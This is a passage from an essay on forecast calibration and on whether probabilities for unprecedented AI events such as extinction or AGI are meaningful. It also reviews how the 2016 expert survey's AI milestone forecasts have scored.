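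Paleka and colleagues give a similar example about a papal conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The observed frequency in her 10% group is 20%, so she looks worse calibrated, though her forecast is more useful and has a slightly better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). That frequency could not have been 10%, because only one cardinal becomes pope, so it had to be either 0 or 20%. Questions about which company will reach a milestone first have the same structure.

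Matching observed frequencies is not enough to rank forecasters, because two perfectly calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while the other says 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

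### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved a theorem about the frequencies that someone should expect if her forecasts are credences. He considers a forecaster who gives a probability each day for an event on the next day, knowing how all the earlier events came out. An evaluator may select which days to check by any rule, provided that he decides about each day before its outcome is known. Write $c_i$ for the forecaster's credence and $y_i$ for the outcome (1 or 0) on the $i$th selected day. If the selection never ends, then

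$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - c_i) \;\to\; 0$$

with probability 1, by the forecaster's own credences. In other words, a coherent forecaster (one whose credences obey the laws of probability) is certain that her average credence and the frequency will come together in the long run.

The reason is that $c_i$ is her expectation of $y_i$, so she expects the next difference to be zero whatever has happened so far. The differences are like her winnings from small bets that she regards as fair, so their average should approach zero over a very long series. If the evaluator selects the days on which she said about 30%, she must expect rain on about 30% of them. The proof doesn't assume that the events are similar or independent, so it would also apply to a long series of unrelated milestones.

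It does assume that she learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster who regards the events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if she also regards them as independent. Suppose she states her credences today in fifty milestones, all with a deadline in 2030. She thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and expects half of the milestones to come true if progress is fast and a tenth if it is slow. Her credence in each milestone is 30%, but she expects the frequency to be about 50% or about 10%, so she can predict that she will look miscalibrated.

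Dawid thought that the theorem damaged the credence view. If the temperature is higher than a coherent forecaster's median on 80% of days, year after year, she has to treat the whole run as a coincidence, because by her own credences each day was an independent even bet. She also cannot correct her next forecast for it, because that forecast was already supposed to take account of her record. Yet forecasts are often poorly calibrated in practice, and no realistic forecaster is certain of her own calibration. Dawid accepted a form of Cromwell's rule, by which nobody should give zero probability to something that could really happen. A coherent forecaster has to break this rule by giving zero probability to her own miscalibration, and Dawid wrote that this had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

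His remedy was for a person to treat her credences as tentatively as a statistical program, which people modify or discard when its predictions go wrong. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve her calibration. He also wondered whether some coherent set of credences could incorporate its own record and so never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that none exists. Suppose, for example, that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster will then be miscalibrated however she revises her method.

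Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem and did not find it embarrassing. He argued that coherence is a mild demand. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though Kadane would expect her to be wrong within days. To have the credences that the theorem describes, she would also need to anticipate every future discovery about the weather and decide in advance how each would change her mind. Someone who had done that could reasonably expect to learn everything eventually. Besides, no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about an infinite one. Frank Lad's *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and rejects limiting frequencies as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. Lad defines calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion, and by his definition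 every coherent person is well calibrated. This protects the credence view from the theorem, but it also means that no coherent person could fail the check.

Kadane's point about human limits seems to make the problem much less serious. A person who answers "10%" on a forecasting platform hasn't worked out credences for every possible future, and her number at best approximates what such credences would give. If events she calls 10% likely keep happening 30% of the time, she can raise her numbers without contradicting any plan she ever made. The theorem also gives her a reason to accept the check, since a coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes as she goes expects to pass it. But an evaluator can't use the theorem to decide whom to believe, because two coherent forecasters who disagree about everything will both expect to pass.

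### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about AI can become calibrated by tossing a coin before each question to decide whether to ask if the milestone will be reached or missed, then answering 50% every time. The correct answer will be "yes" for about half of the questions, whatever happens in AI.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved a much stronger result by treating forecasting as a game in which an opponent, Nature, may choose any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can lose this game, as the hostile weather example showed, but one who may randomise can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the frequencies, whatever the sequence.

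A later version of the method shows how this is possible. The forecaster keeps a record for each probability she uses. Suppose events she called 40% likely have happened a little too often, and events she called 41% likely not quite often enough. She then chooses between 40% and 41% with a coin weighted according to her record, using no information about the event. A "yes" tends to worsen the first record and improve the second, while a "no" does the reverse. With the right weights, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so Nature gains almost nothing by choosing either outcome.

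Vovk and Glenn Shafer extended the result from calibration to any statistical test that amounts to a betting strategy. In such a test, a sceptic bets against the forecasts, and the forecaster can randomise so that the sceptic never becomes infinitely rich. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove expertise. The Brier score is harder to game, because a calibrated forecaster who can't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones scores no better than someone who always forecasts the observed base rate.

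For AI milestones the threat is mostly theoretical, because the guarantee needs many forecasts to become useful. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives a bound on the expected calibration error of such a method. For a forecaster who chooses among 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the bound is about 0.05 after a thousand forecasts. After fifty it is about 0.5, which is useless because always forecasting 50% keeps the error at or below 0.25. The bound covers the worst case, so the method might do better in practice. Still, a good calibration curve over a few dozen milestones is more likely to come from judgement or luck than from this method.

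The 2026 paper is mainly about whether results like these depend on the Brier score. Any proper score splits into a calibration part and a remainder called refinement, which for the Brier score is base-rate uncertainty minus discrimination. Foster and Hart prove that if the calibration error shrinks to zero on the Brier score, it also does so on every bounded proper score. The result doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. If one in ten thousand of the events that a forecaster calls impossible happens, her calibration error is negligible on the Brier score but infinite on the logarithmic score.

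They also show why calibration matters to people who act on forecasts. Consider a company that always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were the true frequency. In hindsight, it may regret not having chosen some other action whenever the forecast was 20%. That regret equals the calibration error, measured by the score that the company's own gains and losses define. Anyone with bounded gains and losses can therefore act on calibrated forecasts as if they were true frequencies without long-run regret of this kind, although better-informed forecasts might have served them better.

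Refinement behaves differently. In their 2023 paper, Foster and Hart introduced "calibeating", which means beating another forecaster's Brier score by at least the amount of that forecaster's calibration error. One simple method is to wait for the other forecast and then state how often events came true on earlier occasions when that forecaster gave the same number. Someone who used this method on forecaster B would soon say almost 100% whenever B said 60%, and almost 0% whenever B said 10%. If B carried on in the same way, her Brier score would stay at 0.055 while the other person's approached zero.

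A forecaster who calibeats another on the Brier score, however, may not do so on other proper scores. Foster and Hart show this with a sequence of ten outcomes. In a similar example, Carol says 20% to five questions, of which one comes true, and 80% to another five, of which four come true. Dan is certain and correct about four of the ten questions, and says 50% to the other six, of which three come true. Both are perfectly calibrated. Dan has the better Brier score, 0.150 to Carol's 0.160, but Carol does very slightly better (0.1754 to 0.1757) on the spherical score, which is also bounded and proper. So evaluators who use different bounded proper scores will eventually agree that a forecaster is calibrated, but may still disagree about which of two calibrated forecasters knows more. A forecaster can calibeat on all these scores at once by staying calibrated within every combination of their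 own forecast and the other forecaster's.

### Van Fraassen's argument and Seidenfeld's reply

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen asked whether frequencies could also justify the laws that credences obey. On Venn's account, a person who judges rain 20% likely has put today in a reference class and estimated how often it rains in that class. John Maynard Keynes had asked why such estimates should obey the laws of probability. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, illustrates the worry with a day in Toronto. Someone consults an almanac and puts the chance of precipitation at one in five, then sees a cold December sky and puts the chance of snow at one in three. Each number may be a correct frequency for its class, but together they make snow more likely than precipitation of any kind.

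Van Fraassen copied the structure of the betting argument instead of trying to write rules for choosing the class. In the betting argument, credences are unreasonable if they guarantee a loss. He counts credences as successful if they are calibrated, and as unreasonable if calibration is impossible from the outset. To test whether it is possible, he imagines adding cases that the person would judge exactly as she judges the present one, and asks whether the frequencies among them could come arbitrarily close to her credences. He proves that they could if and only if her credences obey the laws of probability.

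The person described earlier is 8% confident that an AI will win gold and 80% confident that none will. In any collection of olympiads, the share with an AI gold and the share without one add up to 100%, but her numbers add up to 88%. At least one of her numbers must therefore differ from the corresponding share by six percentage points or more, however the olympiads turn out. If she says 14% and 86% instead, her numbers would exactly match a collection of fifty olympiads with an AI gold in seven. The argument needs only imaginable cases, so it applies even to an event that happens once. It is as permissive as the arguments from betting and accuracy.

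In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued that calibration is not a good measure of success. In the long run and with feedback, every coherent forecaster is practically sure of being calibrated, so calibration gives her no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, scoring her on calibration rewards her for misreporting her credences.

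Suppose B sincerely gives three independent milestones a 60% chance each and seven others 10%, so she expects 2.5 of the ten to come true. If she reports these forecasts honestly, she should expect a calibration error of 0.033, because chance will move the frequencies in her two small groups away from 60% and 10%. If she instead reports 25% for all ten, she should expect an error of only 0.0135. A calibration score therefore gives her an incentive to ignore what she knows about the separate milestones and report the more predictable frequency of a larger class. The full Brier score removes this incentive, since her expected score is lower, and therefore better, if she reports honestly (0.135) than if she reports 25% throughout (0.1875).

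Seidenfeld's objection is decisive against using calibration error as the whole score. It is less of a problem for van Fraassen's theorem, which concerns whether calibration is possible and does not involve rewarding forecasters for achieving it. Van Fraassen also recognised that forecasters want to be informative as well as calibrated, and compared them to scientists, who want theories that are both bold and true.

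### Which forecasts to count together

Van Fraassen noticed that pooling forecasts on different questions can hide bad ones. Suppose that on each of 100 days, someone gives 30% to rain, 50% to rain or snow, and 30% to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, but it snows on 50 days and snows or hails on 60. Of the 200 forecasts at 30%, 60 come true, which is perfect calibration. But the forecasts of rain come true 0% of the time, and the forecasts of rain, snow or hail come true 60% of the time. The forecaster also gives a lower probability to "rain, snow or hail" than to "rain or snow", which is incoherent.

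Good calibration on many easy questions can also hide poor judgement on a hard one. In another of his examples, a person gives rain a probability of one in six, then gives the same probability to a chosen face on each of a thousand rolls of a fair die. She will be well calibrated over the whole set whether or not her judgement of rain is good. Similarly, good calibration on a thousand questions about elections and football offers limited support for one forecast of artificial general intelligence.

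Even when all the questions are about AI, whether a forecaster looks well calibrated can depend on how they are grouped. If she gives 20% to each of 100 milestones and 20 come true, she is perfectly calibrated overall. But suppose 50 of the milestones concern what models can do, and 17 of them (34%) come true, while the other 50 concern how widely companies use AI, and 3 of them (6%) come true. Her forecasts were then too low on capabilities and too high on adoption, and both frequencies are outside the 9–31% that chance would usually allow. The 34% is more relevant to her next forecast about a mathematics benchmark. An evaluator could go on to separate mathematics from coding, and then one benchmark from another, until each group contained a single question.

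An evaluator can also divide the record by the outcome that preceded each question. If a "yes" follows 80% of the time after a "yes" and 20% of the time after a "no", a forecaster who always says 50% will be calibrated overall but 30 points too low after every "yes". Dawid made this point about forecasts that track only the overall frequency. Such a pattern could easily occur in AI, where a breakthrough may make several later milestones more likely. Seidenfeld warned that a calibration curve is useless for correcting someone's forecasts unless the evaluator considers how the questions are connected.

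Evaluators therefore have to choose a reference class, just as Venn's frequentist does. Dawid's theorem suggests that the rule for selecting forecasts must use only information available before the outcomes, since otherwise someone could select every forecast that failed. "All milestones about mathematics" and "all milestones that follow a new model release" are fair classes, but "all milestones that took experts by surprise" is not, because it depends on the outcomes. Choosing the classes before seeing the results also matters, because an evaluator who tries twenty fair classes can expect about one to fall outside its 95% range by chance.

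## Whether unprecedented AI events can have probabilities

A forecaster basing a probability on past cases also has to choose a reference class, and for some AI events it isn't clear that any past case is similar enough. Human extinction caused by AI is the usual example. People who reject probabilities for such events may mean that the number has no meaning, that it is too unreliable to use, or that a government has no right to restrict people's freedom because of it. These objections are separate, since a number with a clear meaning can still be a bad guess, and a reasonable guess can still be a weak justification for a law.

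### Past cases, theory and judgement

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify an extinction estimate to a sceptic. She can cite past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

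Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Different choices of "similar" might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice of comparison cases, called the reference class, matters more in politics. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that the difference from car insurance is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has one clearly correct reference class.

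A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often impacts larger than any on record occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers have estimated the computing power that AGI would need by assuming that it roughly equals the human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find this approach much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it does not address loss of control.

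Extrapolation can fail badly without such physics, even where data are plentiful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve over three orders of magnitude. Extending the curve another seven orders of magnitude, to the whole human population, gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises against taking this estimate seriously. The curve's exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period of the study, and a difference of 1.5 changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion over seven orders of magnitude.

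The only remaining basis for a probability is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
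| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had four months to persuade one another, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

People sometimes trust a forecaster's unexplained judgement because of her good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record justifies trusting forecasts of extinction. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at forecasting elections probably doesn't carry over to aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that a habit of overstating very small risks would be practically undetectable in a forecaster's scores, and they argue that reciprocal scoring solves neither problem.

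In a note, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's real opinion about extinction is often a wide range, and that a proper score then rewards her for reporting the mean. Suppose she thinks the chance is between one in a million and 10%, with every tenfold step in between equally likely. The median of her range is about 0.03%, but the mean is 0.87%. If she lowers the top from 10% to 1%, the mean falls to 0.11%. On the credence reading, 0.87% is a good answer, because someone unsure of a chance should have a credence equal to her average estimate of it. But that number depends mostly on where she sets the top of the range, and she may have almost no evidence about that.

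### Benchmark scores and olympiad medals

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the argument is much weaker against forecasts of most AI milestones. They call milestone forecasts "more achievable and meaningful" and accept that skill at forecasting some milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting others. A forecaster predicting a FrontierMath score can look at earlier scores on the same problems and at how quickly scores rose on older benchmarks.

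In 2022, forecasters had less evidence about whether an AI would win an olympiad gold medal, since none had done so. But an unprecedented event can still resemble past ones, and forecasters had decades of past exams to draw on. Christiano's 8% forecast combined intuition with a rough estimate of how often those exams suited machines. Most forecasts of new achievements probably mix frequencies and intuition in this way.

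AGI is further from any past case, and Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different problem with forecasting it, which is the choice of question. Metaculus asked whether AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters together gave it 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition so weak that the answer meant little for policy, because we can't even tell from exam results whether AI will replace workers. Their agreement also showed that they don't object in principle to probabilities for unprecedented events.

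If similarity is a matter of degree, someone has to decide how much is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor give no cutoff, but they ask for less justification when the policy is mild, such as preparing for economic disruption. A forecast of AGI might therefore be good enough for planning a retraining scheme but not for banning a technology.

### Hájek's point about reference classes

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues against treating credences as a less respectable fallback for events without a reference class. A frequency already depends on the choice of class, and he finds versions of the same problem in the other main accounts of probability, including the view that probabilities are credences.

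In an invented example, 2 of 20 mathematics benchmarks reached a score of 80% within a year of some starting date, but 5 of the 10 newest benchmarks of all kinds did. A frequentist has to choose between 10% and 50% as the probability for a new mathematics benchmark. A forecaster who wants her credence to fit the evidence has to decide how much weight to give each frequency, which is much the same choice. She can avoid this choice by saying that any coherent credence is acceptable, but then she has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by the number.

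Hájek distinguishes what the probability is from which probability to rely on. He thinks the first question goes away if probabilities are always conditional on a description. The benchmark has a probability of 10% as a mathematics benchmark and 50% as a new one, and the two don't conflict. The forecaster still has to decide which to act on. Similarly, Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who calls a patient's probability a credence must still decide which objective considerations should shape it.

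Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem when someone predicts many cases at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. This is more encouraging for a forecaster with hundreds of benchmark questions than for anyone estimating the risk of extinction. The reference class problem therefore can't decide between frequencies and credences, but it makes both less reliable as the available cases become fewer and less similar.

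### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended probabilities for unrepeatable events in 2024 with five arguments.

He first notes that an expert may call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though she thinks Andromeda far less likely. Percentages let her express the difference. This seems right, and it answers the complaint that such numbers mean nothing, because she can at least use them to express how confident she is, even if her confidence isn't reasonable. Numbers can also confuse people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that experts were bewildered.

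Alexander next argues that a probability needn't show how much its author knows. He would give 50% to heads on a fair coin, on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and on an unknown process whose two outcomes he has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The difference in knowledge affects how a forecaster responds to evidence. After ten heads in a row, someone sure that a coin is fair still says 50%, while someone who had thought every degree of bias equally likely should now say 92%. But a reader who sees only "50%" can't tell how much the forecaster knows. A policymaker would often want to know this, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two equal risk estimates can call for different decisions.

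His third argument appeals to Samotsvety's calibration. If the team gives 17% to a president's impeachment, Alexander says, that number also has other properties that 38% lacks. Markets and other good forecasters would arrive at something similar, the number moves sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who used such numbers would do better in the long run than one who guessed. He concludes that we may as well call it the chance of the event, and that anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

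Like calibration, the trader's gains can be seen only over many events, so Alexander's defence of credences in single events relies on frequencies. A track record supports the team's next forecast only if the next question is similar enough to the earlier ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that questions about extinction meet this condition.

Calibration also doesn't make 17% *the* chance of impeachment, since an equally well-calibrated team with better sources might say 60%. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts and superforecasters of 2022 were supposed to converge but did not. The extinction forecasts therefore lack agreement among good forecasters, which is at least one of the properties he thinks make a probability worth having.

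Fourth, he answers the charge that people use probabilities instead of reasoning. He says that a probability is the result of reasoning, and that reporting the 20% chance the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives to an AI catastrophe is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. In his view, readers learn from such a report that a knowledgeable person has arguments they might want to read. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because climatologists largely agree, whereas the upper quartile of the AI experts' forecasts in the tournament was 48 times the lower quartile.

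The reasoning can also be quite loose. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forum writer multiplies probabilities for 11 separate claims and gets about 37.5%. That seemed far too high, so the writer adjusted it for biases and omitted factors and ended at 3.38%. A year later the estimate was 17.42%. Alexander accepts that people have to filter formal models through informal judgement, but here doing so lowered the original estimate by a factor of eleven.

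Finally, Alexander agrees that AI is harder to model than rockets or politics, and says people should hold their probabilities about it less firmly. He thinks someone with no knowledge should give a 50% chance that AI destroys the world, and that anyone who finds 50% absurd must know something, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the 50% depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A person who knew nothing and considered three outcomes (AI destroys the world, damages it or leaves it unharmed) could as easily say a third. His better point is that we do know something. He starts from the record of past technologies and adjusts because AI seems more dangerous than an ordinary invention. This method combines a reference class with a judgement about how far to depart from it, and Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what supports the size of the adjustment.

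### Chugg and Masrani's reply

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani answered Alexander's five arguments in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast Increments. They are critical rationalists, followers of Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. The episode's notes list "Why we're not defending frequentism as a philosophy" as a topic. Chugg and Masrani reject Alexander's treatment of 50% because they think one number shouldn't mean both "equally likely" and "no idea".

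Masrani had explained the position at length in an earlier letter, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020). He works on Bayesian methods in machine learning and is happy to use probabilities that counts or simulations constrain, but objects to those that nothing constrains. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from an expert view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost everything within a century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is 0.00001%. He says that neither number gives the other person anything to criticise, so nobody learns anything from the exchange.

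He is equally unimpressed by calibration. His example is Alexander's own record for 2019.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 60% | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| 70% | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| 80% | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| 90% | 17 | 16 | 94% |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Alexander's record is good. Perfectly calibrated confidence would have produced about 80 right answers out of 109, and he got 86, a difference that chance could easily explain. But Masrani says we learn only about Alexander from this record, not about the future, and could have learned the same thing from a pub quiz. He argues that the objective probability of a single future event is undefined because there is nothing to measure.

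This argument about meaning works against someone who claims that 17% is a measured property of the world, but not against a forecaster who says that 17% is her credence, because she claims to have measured only her own confidence. Masrani replies that people have feelings of confidence, but that nobody has shown these feelings to be numbers that add up to one. That is a fair point about psychology, but a person can still choose to state a number and be scored on it, and the record above suggests that the number can be informative.

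Masrani proposes replacing probabilities with a method in which people invent options, criticise them as hard as they can, and act on whichever survives. He discusses Alexander's story of a president who learns that a flying saucer is approaching. Alexander thinks that putting the army on alert, but not the banana plantations, implies a judgement about what is likely, whereas Masrani thinks the president simply sees that alerting the plantations would accomplish nothing. The method is good at producing options that a table of probabilities would leave out. For example, a friend who was wondering whether to quit his job might do better to ask for part-time work. But "it would accomplish nothing" sounds like a confident forecast, and the president may not be able to work out from criticism alone how much to spend on a precaution that will probably be unnecessary.

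One of Masrani's arguments would apply to AI milestones as much as to extinction. Following Popper, he rules out probabilistic forecasts of anything that depends on knowledge people have yet to discover, such as superintelligent AI, but allows them for comets and volcanoes. An AI's olympiad gold medal in 2025, for example, depended on discoveries nobody had made in 2022. If he is right, forecasters should do no better at telling which AI milestones will be reached than someone who knows only the overall rate. Unlike the objection about meaning, this one can be tested, using the discrimination term of the Brier score.

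### Hickman on accountability

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that numbers make it easier to hold forecasters to account. People who avoid percentages still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

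Her best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, one headline said Moscow probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another headline said it would not happen. The Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The Brier scores for those forecasts are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09, but nobody can calculate a score for "distinct possibility".

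Another of Hickman's examples shows, perhaps unintentionally, that numerical probabilities can help people find mistakes that nobody could find in words like "negligible" and "more worrying". She imagines a sceptic who gives extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman describes the increase after the attack as tenfold, and a rise to one in 100,000 would be consistent.

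Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after the event, so Hickman suggests checking forecasts on shorter-run questions. On this view, people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI deserve less trust when they dismiss the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this approach for milestones. They disagree with Hickman about the step from predicting how fast AI will improve to predicting whether it will kill everyone.

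A follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the step is large. It included 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Much of their disagreement came from general differences in worldview. Hickman finds this unsurprising and does not see it as a reason to stop forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor take it as a sign that evidence has little influence on the estimates. Both views could be right, but if worldviews mostly determine the estimates, the average estimate will depend mostly on who took part.

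### From a probability to a law

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academics or companies using extinction forecasts, but they hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wanted to stop companies from releasing open AI models would have to explain the reason to those harmed by the ban, and a forecaster's 3% estimate would not count as an explanation.

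This demand applies to words as much as to numbers. A law needs the same justification if it rests on "a serious risk" or on whichever argument survived Masrani's process of criticism. But people can multiply numbers. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) discusses the argument that even a 1% credence in extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% favours. On that reasoning, it matters a great deal whether the credence is 1% or far smaller.

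The figure can also depend on how the question is asked. titotal quotes a survey in which college graduates gave a median probability of 2% to AI-caused extinction by 2100. A follow-up showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had them fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. With eight billion people alive, 2% corresponds to an expected 160 million deaths and 1 in 30 million to about 270. A cost-benefit analysis could not use both answers, and the answers themselves give no reason to prefer either one. The respondents were members of the public, and experts may be more consistent.

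Policymakers also need to know what difference an intervention would make. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that we can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. There is no similar baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A single probability of extinction reflects both the danger and everyone's efforts to prevent it, so a government can't use it to work out how much further a new law would reduce the risk.

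Another commenter asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. They had partly anticipated this objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a moral position that doesn't follow from anything about probability, and people who think a government's main duty is to protect its citizens may place the burden elsewhere.

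### Later statements

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) repeats that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". It puts more weight on uncertainty about whether a policy would help or do harm, and recommends measures that would be useful whether or not the risk is large. Narayanan and Kapoor say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but they also call their predictions the "median outcome", which is hard to understand without at least a rough probability distribution.

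Kapoor and Narayanan have remained willing to forecast milestones. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement from November 2025 by Kapoor and people on the other side of the debate, predicts that existing benchmarks will likely saturate by 2028, but adds that high scores are not the same as automating real work. In June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still described AI in their newsletter as a "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

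Alexander also still uses probabilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he spreads his uncertainty over a wide range of dates. He includes dates after 2045 partly because he might be fundamentally wrong and partly to allow for the view of the AI as Normal Technology team.

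## How forecasts of AI milestones have scored so far

Enough AI forecasts have now resolved to begin testing Masrani's claim that nobody can forecast what depends on future discoveries, although Sarma and colleagues still list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some studies of these forecasts compare the number of milestones reached with the number expected, some score each outcome separately, and some report only how far the result was from the median forecast.

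### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or writing a song good enough for the top forty. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, he scored the probabilities for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a public result.

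Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, while the median answers implied about 9. The observed frequency was therefore close to the average credence, but this test is easy to pass because any count from about 5 to 14 would have been compatible with the forecasts if the tasks were independent.

The Brier score depends on which tasks the researchers picked as well as how many. They scored 0.19, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who knew in advance that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could do better than 50% answers by giving each task 31%, which would score 0.215. When Levermore reassigned the researchers' dates to the tasks at random, the score rose to 0.31, though this was a single draw and the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27. So the researchers seem to have known something about which tasks would come first,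 which counts against Masrani. But their advantage over 0.215 would have disappeared if AI had achieved just two more of the tasks that Levermore scored at 10%.

Those rulings were partly subjective. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15, and laboratories may have achieved some tasks without announcing it. He also rounded the forecasts, which made the researchers look more cautious than they were. For example, if they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he treated it as having a 10% chance within five and a half years.

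The researchers would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or two thirds as long (0.27). The overall pace they expected was therefore about right for those years, at least by Levermore's rulings.

The answers changed with the form of the question, so it is less clear whose credences he was scoring. When respondents were asked for the year by which there was an even chance of an AI-written top-forty hit, the median answer was ten years away. When they were asked for the probability of one within ten years, the median was 27.5%. If AI had not written a top-forty hit within ten years, the first answer would receive a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.08, where lower is better.

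Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls the accuracy of these 352 experts "mind-boggling" and says that at the 90% level they were wrong only once, about the video game Angry Birds. But by Levermore's count, the researchers had given only one of the 32 tasks more than a 90% chance of being achieved by the time he checked. If that task was Angry Birds, their only forecast above 90% was wrong.

### Metaculus on 64 yes/no questions and 88 quantities

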